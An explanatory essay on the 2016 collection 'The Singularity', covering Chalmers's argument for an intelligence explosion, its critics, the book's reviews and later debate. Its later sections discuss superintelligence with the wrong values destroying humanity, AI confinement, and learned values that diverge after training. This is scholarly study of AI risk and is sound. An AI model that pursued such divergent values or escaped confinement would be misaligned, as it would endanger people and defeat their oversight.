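# "The Singularity" (2016), edited by Uziel Awret: Chalmers's Argument and His Critics

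## How the book came about, what it contains and how it was reviewed

*The Singularity* (2016), edited by Uziel Awret, is a collection of essays on whether machines will become far more intelligent than people, and what would happen to people if they did. Its subtitle is *Could Artificial Intelligence Really Out-Think Us (and Would We Want It To)?* The book starts with a long 2010 paper by David Chalmers, a philosopher famous for his work on consciousness, who argues that such machines will exist within centuries unless something prevents it. Twenty-six commentaries follow, by philosophers, AI researchers and others in fields from physics to psychiatry, and Chalmers replies to them at the end. Nearly all of the book had already appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* by the end of 2012.

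### The argument under discussion

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would do it better than people can. It could therefore build a machine better than itself, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything else. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He also thought that human survival depended on building it early, and guessed that it would run on vast artificial neural circuitry.

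The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983, and it has since taken on several meanings, which Chalmers (2010) distinguishes at the start of *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. Some people mean only that technology changes faster and faster, with unpredictable consequences. Others mean a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Simple arithmetic shows how speed could do so. Suppose that intelligent machines design computer chips, and that their speed doubles every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series is over in four years (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4). Chalmers grants that physics would stop this at some point. He uses the word in a more moderate sense, for Good's intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence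 in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one, whether or not speed also increases.

Chalmers then fixes three labels:

- **AI** is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is artificial intelligence above the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

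The labels only make sense if one can measure intelligence and compare it between systems, which Chalmers assumes for simplicity. He also stipulates that behaviour alone is the measure, so the argument does not require knowing whether the machines are conscious.

In Chalmers's argument, a **defeater** is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war that sets technology back, a lack of resources, and a decision to stop research towards superintelligence because it is judged a bad idea. The definition does not cover everything that could prevent a singularity. If it did, Chalmers's conclusion would be empty, since everyone agrees that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

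The argument itself takes four lines:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three steps, so it also means within centuries, with about one more century allowed. Chalmers calls the three premises equivalence, extension and amplification, and he defends each separately. He supports the first by appeal to brain emulation and evolution, the second by appeal to methods that engineers can extend, and the third by claiming that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. He sets the argument out this pedantically so that anyone who rejects the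 conclusion has to say which line is wrong.

### From a talk to a book

In his reply to the commentators, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers traces his thinking about the idea to the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. It felt like his own idea, but he suspects he got it from others; he had certainly come across Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which discusses it. He argued for the possibility on Australian television in 1996, and a year later he encountered the word "singularity" on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI.

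Chalmers worked the argument out properly because he was invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference held in New York in October 2009. He gave the talk again at several universities, had a written version online by May 2010, and published it later that year as a 59-page paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (volume 17, numbers 9–10). In the paper he complains that academics had mostly ignored Good and left the subject to internet forums, popular books and the workshops of the Singularity Institute, an independent research organisation. He wanted to make the reasoning more rigorous and to get philosophers and scientists to look at it. He does not claim that his main themes are new.

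The symposium grew out of a conversation at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given a plenary talk on the singularity. At one of the "end of consciousness" parties that close the event, he and Awret discussed building a special issue around the talk. Awret studied physics and biophysics and teaches physics at a university in Washington. He recalls in his *Introduction* (2012) that the plan was to collect responses from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, biologists and others, some by invitation and some by open submission. Early lists of contributors included people who do not appear in the published issues, among them the philosophers Ned Block and Paul Churchland and the novelist Robert Sawyer. The responses filled two double issues, which the journal published in 2012 as volume 19, numbers 1–2 and 7–8.

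Awret's introduction wrongly places Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) in the first issue. It appeared in the second, at pages 103–130, according to Oxford University's publication record. Presumably the article moved after Awret had written about it. The second issue did not exist yet when he described it, and his summary also omits three of its eventual contributors, Selmer Bringsjord, Joseph Corabi and Eric Steinhart. So each issue had thirteen commentaries, and Chalmers's reply closed the second.

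Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher, released the whole exchange as a book in November 2016. The paperback has 426 pages. The main addition is a preface by Bryan Appleyard, a journalist at *The Sunday Times*, listed in Chalmers and Awret's table of contents as "An Unbeliever's Introduction to the Singularity". Appleyard holds that if a singularity did happen, no one could predict what would follow, and "there is nothing merely human that is worth saying" about it. He thinks the idea still deserves attention because it so strongly grips people's imagination today and because people are already letting their machines overtake them.

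Otherwise the publisher seems to have changed little. The biographical notes in Awret and Chalmers's front matter still describe Bostrom as currently writing a book about machine intelligence, although that book, *Superintelligence*, had been out for two years. The journal had printed a faulty draft of the AI researcher Drew McDermott's response because of a mix-up between him and the editors, and McDermott put a corrected version on his Yale website. The collection probably contains the faulty draft, since its copyright page gives the journal issues as the origin of the commentaries and mentions no corrections, though this isn't proof. A reader who wants McDermott's actual argument would do better with the corrected version.

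### The commentators

The table follows the order of the book. The first thirteen commentaries, from Blackmore to Yampolskiy, come from the first issue, and the rest from the second. The last column shows where Chalmers places each contributor in the count of opinion in his reply.

| Author | Field | Main question | Attitude to a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan Blackmore | Psychology | Does anyone survive from one moment to the next, uploaded or not? | Sympathetic |
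| Damien Broderick | Writer | How did science fiction anticipate the singularity? | Sympathetic |
| Barry Dainton | Philosophy | What preserves identity, and do we already live in a simulation? | Sympathetic |
| Daniel Dennett | Philosophy | Why does Chalmers think consciousness is a further fact? | Mildly sceptical |
| Ben Goertzel | AI | Should people build an "AI Nanny" to delay the singularity? | Sympathetic |
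| Susan Greenfield | Neuroscience | Can computation amount to understanding? | Firmly sceptical |
| Robin Hanson | Economics | Is conflict with future AI just another conflict between generations? | Mildly sceptical |
| Francis Heylighen | Cybernetics | Can there be intelligence without a body and surroundings? | Firmly sceptical |
| Marcus Hutter | AI | What would a singularity look like from inside and from outside? | Firmly for |
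| Drew McDermott | AI | Can the methods that yield AI carry on to superintelligence? | Firmly sceptical |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | AI | What do self-rewriting programs imply about a singularity? | Firmly for |
| Frank Tipler | Physics | Do the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable? | Firmly for |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI | Can people keep a dangerous AI confined? | Sympathetic |
| Igor Aleksander | AI | Can people design machines that design as well as people do? | Firmly sceptical |
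| Selmer Bringsjord | Philosophy | Does the theory of computation rule out AI++? | Firmly sceptical |
| Richard Brown | Philosophy | Would a simulated brain be conscious? | Not placed |
| Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider | Philosophy | Would a person survive uploading? | Sympathetic |
| Ray Kurzweil | AI | What can science say about machine consciousness? | Firmly for |
| Pamela McCorduck | Writer | What might stop a singularity, and whose values would AI have? | Sympathetic |
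| Chris Nunn | Psychiatry | Does intelligence depend on context and culture? | Firmly sceptical |
| Arkady Plotnitsky | Cultural studies | Is the brain too complex to emulate? | Firmly sceptical |
| Jesse Prinz | Philosophy | Will humanity perish before a singularity arrives? | Mildly sceptical |
| Murray Shanahan | AI | Might a superintelligence lose the self-centred motives of humans? | Sympathetic |
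| Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom | Singularity Institute; philosophy | How hard was it for evolution to produce intelligence? | Sympathetic |
| Eric Steinhart | Philosophy | How did theology anticipate the singularity? | Sympathetic |
| Burton Voorhees | Mathematics | What follows if artificial senses improve exponentially? | Sympathetic |

That makes four firmly for, eleven sympathetic, three mildly sceptical and seven firmly sceptical, which is 25 articles out of 26. The missing one is Brown's, which Chalmers lists elsewhere among the articles mainly about consciousness, so he evidently just left it out of this count. The numbers are rough (he writes "about four" and "eleven or so"), and they are not a poll of experts, because the contributors either accepted an invitation to write about the singularity or sent in something unasked. "Sympathetic" also covers anyone who discusses the possibility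 in a friendly way. Blackmore's four pages, for example, are about personal identity.

Only about twelve of the articles deal mainly with whether AI or a singularity will happen at all. The others discuss how to steer a singularity, what it would be like, consciousness, personal identity, and the idea's connections to other fields. The four-line argument was meant to make sceptics engage with its premises, but by Chalmers's count only three of the seven firm sceptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, do so in detail.

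McDermott and Dennett say that people should worry about other things instead. McDermott names environmental catastrophe first and then nuclear war, while Dennett names dependence on the internet. Chalmers replies that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred or so people ought to be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

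The two articles on other fields are somewhat separate from the debate. Broderick, who has written novels about the singularity, surveys its forerunners in science fiction. Steinhart finds old versions of several of the key ideas in theology. Chalmers enjoys both articles but points out that very few of the works they discuss contain a singularity in his sense, in which each generation builds a more intelligent one. The closest is John Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), in which humans under attack from aliens design machines that design smarter machines, until the last of them can win the war. Most of the other stories simply feature beings more intelligent than humans.

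### Reviews and afterlife

The philosopher Stephen Cave reviewed the book favourably in *AI vs IQ*, for *Literary Review*. He admits that he had been a sceptic, put off by the quasi-religious awe around the subject, but says he has been coming round to the view that there is good reason to take it seriously. He calls Chalmers the first important mainstream philosopher to take the idea at face value. He was most interested in the disagreement over whether great intelligence brings good values with it, and he thought Appleyard's preface brilliant. The review is short and mostly describes the contributors' positions without testing them.

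In *New Scientist*, the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling called the collection "certainly the best book about the singularity", but he also described the scholars in it as "grappling with ghosts".

John Walker, reviewing the book in *Reading List* on his own website in March 2017, hated most of it. He found many big questions and very few big answers, and the chapters by academic philosophers struck him as word games. One contributor seemed to him a confidence man and another a crackpot, and he counted those two among the more interesting. He also complained that the copy-editing was mediocre, that there was no index, and that cross-references in the Kindle edition gave page numbers, which that edition lacks. His complaint about the copy-editing is plausible, since Awret's introduction, as the journal printed it, calls Pamela McCorduck "Barbara".

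Walker's larger complaint is weaker. He holds that philosophers are the wrong people to ask, because each of these questions has an objective answer that experiment can settle. That is fair for some of them, such as whether superintelligence will arrive. But he says the same about whether an uploaded mind would be conscious, and earlier in the review he asks how anyone can be sure that other humans are conscious. No experiment he describes would settle that, and it is the sort of problem the philosophers in the book are writing about.

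Schneider also reprinted the target paper in the second edition of her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2016). The part on uploading appeared separately, alongside a rebuttal by the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), a collection that Broderick edited with Russell Blackford.

Before the symposium came out, readers discussed it on LessWrong, an internet forum where the singularity had long been a common topic. One expected most of the commentators to be negative or dismissive, and thought the main obstacle had always been getting the subject taken seriously, rather than answering counterarguments. Another hoped the symposium would give cover to junior academics who were already interested but did not feel free to publish on the subject, and warned that other fields, such as decision theory and cognitive science, would need similar efforts. There is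 some sign that the subject gained acceptance, at least in philosophy. According to the abstract in the Australian National University's entry for Chalmers's *The Singularity*, the paper led philosophers of mind to take uploading and the singularity more seriously. Abstracts are partly promotional, but the entry also counts 427 citations.

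## Whether superintelligence will come

Chalmers's argument has three premises: people will build AI, AI will soon lead to AI+, and AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Most of the firm sceptics in the book dispute the first. By late 2026 that looks like the wrong premise to dispute, because machine learning has gone a long way towards making it true. The third premise is the doubtful one, and it got the least attention.

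### Human-level AI

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws, both individually and in their interactions. The body's other organs seem to be machines in this sense. To emulate the brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which makes line 3 close to true by definition. It also lets him set aside the objection of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that an emulated brain might lack a mind. If the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures,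 as the physicist Roger Penrose thinks, engineers could still try to build those processes into a machine. A nonphysical mind that acts on the brain and that nobody can copy would be a real problem for the argument. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong kind, though he considers the question open.

Plotnitsky attacks line 2, denying, in Awret's summary, that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers replies that he has allowed centuries for this. He expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by 2100. He allows another century for whatever else inside the neurons and in the brain's overall layout matters for intelligent behaviour, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these are "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

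He could also have said that an emulation doesn't have to be perfect. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith later made a similar objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that nobody can perfectly model anything as complex as the human neurocognitive system. A reply to their book, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, holds that they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that AI may not need a perfect model anyway. That seems a good answer to Plotnitsky too, since Chalmers asks only for approximate behaviour.

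The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Shulman and Bostrom object that the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not by itself show that it evolves easily. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced it, the intelligent beings on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them.

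How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. According to the self-indication assumption, existing is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. This favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but some people object to favouring it almost before considering any fossil evidence. Without the assumption, one needs evidence that human existence does not guarantee, such as the intelligence of octopuses. It evolved separately, and humans would exist even if octopuses were not intelligent. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. But the record rules out many particular ways this could be true, so the argument from evolution should still raise one's confidence in human-level AI.

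Shulman and Bostrom also estimate how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution. They estimate that the world's animals have 10²⁵ neurons in total, about a tenth of them in insects. To simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers were improving by a factor of ten about every 6.7 years, so another century at that pace would end just short of the lowest estimate. Engineers could skip much of what evolution selected for, such as immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

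Chalmers took these worries seriously enough to rest the premise mainly on the argument from emulation and give the argument from evolution a secondary role, since, as he points out, one sound argument is enough.

Greenfield, Heylighen and Nunn hold that intelligence is more than information-processing. As Chalmers describes their objections, Greenfield fears that AI will lack understanding, Heylighen that it will lack a body, and Nunn that it will lack a culture. Chalmers answers that engineers can put an AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or use more computing power to simulate its surroundings along with its brain. He also says that his argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence". This last reply is a bit quick. An emulation reproduces behaviour by definition, but if Greenfield means something more than behaviour, Chalmers also needs his separate view that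 the right computational structure brings understanding with it.

Aleksander doubts that superintelligence will come, because existing AI was a long way from human level and because he thinks that designing anything above that level would take complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replied that the distance is a reason to doubt that human-level AI will arrive within years, and perhaps within decades, but hardly within centuries. He also thought that emulation, artificial evolution or machine learning could produce intelligence before anybody understood it, and he has turned out to be right about this. The people who build the leading models don't fully understand the models or themselves. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to give, and that Anthropic's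 team is shifting its effort elsewhere.

Chalmers was too cautious about the timing, though. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, although he gave it better than even odds by 2100. He thought the bottleneck was software and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, but sixteen years later AI does original research.

The average human can't do that. Whether such a system already counts as AI in Chalmers's sense depends on how one weighs what it does very well against what it does badly. His definition provides no way to weigh them because it assumes a single scale of intelligence. Still, few people would now bet that another fourteen years will pass without human-level AI.

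### From human level to beyond it

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on extendible methods, which are methods that engineers can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. It follows from this definition that if people produce AI by such a method, they will soon be able to extend it and get AI+. It is an open question whether AI will come from an extendible method.

Improving some methods of making human-level intelligence doesn't produce greater intelligence. Having children is one such method, since, as Chalmers points out, better sex doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation is another, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. So his main argument for the first premise does not establish the second. He suggests that emulations would help people find another route to greater intelligence. They could run on faster hardware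 or in large clusters, and researchers could modify them or use them to learn how thinking works. Ordinary programs and learning algorithms, by contrast, can nearly always be improved.

McDermott doubts this. As Awret summarises him, he argues that neither software nor hardware is sure to be extendible, since hardware breakthroughs come unpredictably and in jumps. Chalmers takes him to mean that no method extends without limit, and answers that the second premise needs only a small extension past the human level. To deny this, one would have to believe that humans are about as intelligent as anything can be, or that human ability to create intelligence happens to stop exactly at the human level. Neither is very plausible, and machine learning has shown no sign of either limit. Developers have kept getting more capable systems by improving the algorithms and adding data and computing power.

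### From beyond human level to superintelligence

For the third premise Chalmers uses mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between them. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is by definition one that an AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than its creator. Then:

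1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

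The whole argument depends on line 2, which in turn depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains in intelligence instead halved with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the machines would reach 1.10 times the starting level, then 1.155, then 1.184. Every machine would be more intelligent than its maker, but the level would never get much past 1.21, which is far short of superintelligence.

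McDermott objects along these lines. He calls the argument unsound because a series of ever smaller increases "will reach a limit". Chalmers replies that he has overlooked the definition of δ, which sets a minimum for every step. Chalmers is right about the logic. In the example the first machine makes a successor only 5% better than itself, so the successor doesn't count as an AI₂ and the sequence stops at AI₁. But then line 2 is false, and an argument with a false premise is also unsound, which may be all McDermott meant. Chalmers grants that one can question line 2 but says that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to. The definition therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which now depends on whether the gains would in fact shrink.

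Shrinking gains could also undermine Chalmers's argument without putting a ceiling on intelligence. If the gain at the nth generation were 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence could grow without limit, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, and Chalmers needs it within decades.

In the target paper, Chalmers names three "structural obstacles". Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish once they do. He considers the last the most serious, but replies that the thesis need hold only for some type of system and for perhaps a hundred steps. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit. He also expects 10% gains to produce breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and gives the example of Alan Turing,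 whose fairly small advantage over an average person in design ability made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Even if these arguments fail, he thinks speed could be enough, because a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody that shows how much the thesis assumes. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suggests that this reasoning may fail because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the capacity of the brain may bring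 diminishing returns. A believer in the intelligence explosion can say that designing AI is different, but has to explain why.

Bringsjord tries to rule out superintelligence with the theory of computation. In Chalmers's account, Bringsjord places AI in the class of systems that can compute whatever a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can. He argues that superintelligence would have to be in a more powerful class, and that nothing in the lower class can create anything in the higher one. Chalmers's best answer is that intelligence varies enormously within a class. If humans are in the lower class, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it.

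Bringsjord also argues that humans belong to the higher class, which would rule out even human-level AI. But if he is right, nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, and engineers could perhaps use them as brains do.

### Whether intelligence is a single thing

According to Chalmers, Dennett's one concrete objection is that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. Dennett (2015) kept his low opinion of the singularity, comparing it in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* to a story that spreads because it is faintly plausible and makes people shudder. This comparison may explain the idea's popularity, but it doesn't address the premises of Chalmers's argument.

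Chalmers had a stronger answer available in the target paper, where he restates the argument without any general measure of intelligence. It needs only some capacity G, such as programming ability, and some capacity H that people care about, such as a kind of reasoning. Let G′(x) be the highest level of G that x can give to a system it creates. Two things have to be true of G:

- People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
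- If system a has more G than system b, then G′(a)/G′(b) is at least G(a)/G(b).

Then if the first machine has δ times the human level of G, it can create one with at least δ² times the human level, which can create one with δ³ times, and so on. If a high enough G always brings a higher H, then H explodes too.

This deals with Dennett's worry, but the condition on the ratios is just the proportionality thesis for a single capacity. The restatement also reveals what Chalmers calls correlation obstacles, since programming ability might explode while the ability to do science or make peace does not improve. He hopes that good designers could at least create systems with abilities they themselves lack, so that an unhappy designer might still make happy machines.

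Hanson accepts Chalmers's conclusion but complains that it is too weak to be interesting, because existing trends already lead there. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture and the economy are growing too. Chalmers replies that 300 years of the Flynn effect would add 90 points, which might amount to AI+ but is far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse. He adds that Hanson gives no argument that growth could speed up enough to produce a gap that large within centuries.

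Hanson points out that growth has sped up enormously twice before. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every few months. But two jumps are not much to extrapolate from, and something would have to cause the third. Machines that design better machines are the obvious candidate, so Hanson's trend may well depend on the mechanism he considers unnecessary.

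### The proportionality thesis since 2012

Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that his argument might largely depend on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since criticized the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He objects that Turing is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He also thinks that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since many people alive then were more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing such machines. Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little positive support.

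Thorstad also gives reasons to expect diminishing returns. Good ideas become harder to find, so a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best circuits had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Across chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing brought roughly linear gains in performance.

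This last point is weaker than it looks. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each additional 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had warned that any measure on which his argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails. Thorstad also argues against accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude, which is more than Chalmers needs. Steady 10% gains would be enough for his argument if they continued.

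Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find is more difficult to answer, but it doesn't settle the matter either. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but the doublings continued because companies put in vastly more labour and capital. Thorstad says that this can't go on, and with human researchers it probably can't. But if AI does the research, success brings more and better researchers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues on this basis that a century of technological progress could take place within a few years. Thorstad replies that the problems get harder no matter who works on them. The outcome therefore depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, which neither side can determine from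 the definition of intelligence.

AI researchers have been divided too. Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that machines would probably surpass humans but that a singularity was unlikely. Yampolskiy (2017) went through Walsh's six arguments and came to similar conclusions, though he thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

In 2012, Schmidhuber already believed the work was nearly done because of his "Gödel machines", programs that rewrite themselves when they can prove the change is an improvement. Chalmers advised caution about researchers who promote their own frameworks, and noted that practice lagged far behind theory. AI has since begun to help improve AI, but through trial and error by large trained networks, without such proofs.

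More capable models may well be better at research, but the proportionality thesis also requires the models they help to build to be better by as much, and that doesn't follow. A few years of fast gains wouldn't settle the question either, because fast growth can slow. Thorstad's example is world population, which grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

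Even if the thesis holds, a defeater could prevent superintelligence. Chalmers calls this a manifestation obstacle and thinks it is the most serious kind of obstacle. Prinz expects a disaster to prevent it. Resources could also run out, as they do in most feedback loops in nature, though Chalmers expects enough energy for many generations of AI+. He thinks a lack of motivation is more likely, either in people or in AI+ systems, which might see that creating their successors is not in their interest. When Chalmers discussed the risks with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

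## Whether its values and effects can be shaped

If nothing prevents superintelligence, what happens afterwards will depend largely on what it values. Chalmers uses "values" broadly, for a system's goals, desires and preferences. He admits that ascribing these to machines may be anthropomorphic, but he does so as a working assumption. A powerful system with the wrong values would be a disaster for people even if it didn't hate them. For example, Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run if the system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence.

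### Intelligence and morality

How worried one should be depends partly on whether values are independent of reason. David Hume thought they are, which means that a system could value anything, however intelligent and rational it was. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant is right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, then an intelligence explosion should lead to a morality explosion. Designers would find it harder to fix the values of later systems, because those systems might reject their makers' values as irrational, but the designers would also have less need to fix them.

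Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He points out that intelligence and rationality may not always go together, and that Kant may have had in mind a special sort of rationality that already includes morality. But he doesn't think Hume's view obviously fits every possible AI. Engineers can certainly build at least limited systems that keep their goals separate from their reasoning, but human minds may not work that way, and it may not be a good way to build AI.

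For practical purposes, a Humean only has to show that some route leads to superintelligence without good values. Such a route is easy to imagine on Chalmers's definitions, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine that outdid everyone at science and engineering, and used both only to make paperclips, would count as superintelligent. A Kantian could deny that the machine was fully rational, but that would not make it less dangerous.

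The Kantian view is also less reassuring than it sounds. Chalmers says that people could presumably expect supermoral machines to be benign. But earlier in the paper he grants that there is a case that replacing humanity with nonhuman systems would be objectively good, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. A supermoral machine might accept that case. Awret counts Schmidhuber's self-rewriting programs as Kantian because they revise their own values, and says they would still be Kantian even if they decided to rid the planet of sentient biological life.

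The book's most confident optimist is the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, argues that the known laws of physics guarantee a singularity and that it will be good. As Chalmers reconstructs the physics, it goes roughly like this:

1. If the universe expanded for ever, black holes would evaporate, which would violate unitarity (roughly, the rule that quantum processes never destroy information). So the universe must end in collapse.
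2. The collapse would break the second law of thermodynamics unless the universe went through an infinite series of uneven contractions, or "Kasner crushings".
3. Only intelligent beings could bring these about, and carbon-based life could not survive so close to the end.
4. So there must be artificial intelligence.

Chalmers says he lacks the expertise to assess this, but he expects most physicists to question whether evaporating black holes violate unitarity and whether the universe must collapse. Apart from the physics, he objects that beings that were neither carbon-based nor artificial could produce the contractions just as well, and that Tipler gives no reason why an AI no more intelligent than a human couldn't. One could add that a collapse in the remote future is no reason to expect superintelligence within centuries.

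Tipler calls the singularity good because life of any sort can survive only if it happens, and because science and rationality have a built-in ethical system that would keep AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so". This ethical system seems to consist mainly of honesty. In Awret's summary, AI+ must be honest to produce good science. But honesty gives little assurance that humans would survive, since a researcher can report every result truthfully and still treat experimental subjects cruelly.

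### Chalmers's advice

Since reason may not give AI good values, Chalmers considers how people could. He advises that the first AI be human-based if possible, developed by emulating or enhancing human brains. If that isn't possible, designers should give it values friendly to humans. He also advises that the first systems be averse to creating successors, that everyone go slowly, and that the early work take place in virtual worlds.

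Human-based AI is attractive because it would start with human values, whose imperfections people at least understand well. An emulation might still come to differ from its original, for example by caring more about other emulations than about people with bodies. This route might also let people keep up with the machines by uploading themselves. But Chalmers thought that other research might well get there first, and it has. Today's leading models are not emulations, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they don't fit neatly into his division between human-based and other AI.

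Chalmers suggests making other systems value human survival and well-being, obedience to human commands, and much else that people value, such as peace and justice. A designer could make a system value these things directly, but it might then compete with people for the things that both want. The designer could instead make it value the fulfilment of whatever humans value, but it might then satisfy human values by changing them into something easier to satisfy.

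According to Awret, Pamela McCorduck, who writes about the history of AI, thinks human values are too varied for simple schemes of this kind. That seems right for most of Chalmers's list, since people who all value justice disagree about what is just. Chalmers mentions that many people would welcome immortality and others would not. But McCorduck's objection is weaker against the most basic items. Hardly anyone wants a machine to wipe out humanity, so designers could agree on that and leave much else open.

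Getting the values into the machine is another problem. Engineers who program an AI directly can write its goals into it, for instance as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. If the AI learns its values instead, engineers can influence them only through its initial state, the learning algorithm and its training. They can reward certain actions, which disposes the system to act that way, but different values can lead to the same actions in training and to different ones later. This is now a practical problem, since today's leading models come from machine learning. Artificial evolution worries Chalmers more, because systems that have evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species.

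Even good values might not last through many generations of machines. In a crisis, for example, Chalmers suggests that a system might have to build a powerful successor immediately to save the world, with no time to get the successor's values right. Yudkowsky has proposed designing AI that provably keeps benign values and provably passes them on. Chalmers considers this an ideal to aim for, but thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI to meet it. He would settle for ensuring, as far as possible, that the first AI+ has the right values, and then leaving it to AI+ to work out how to preserve them.

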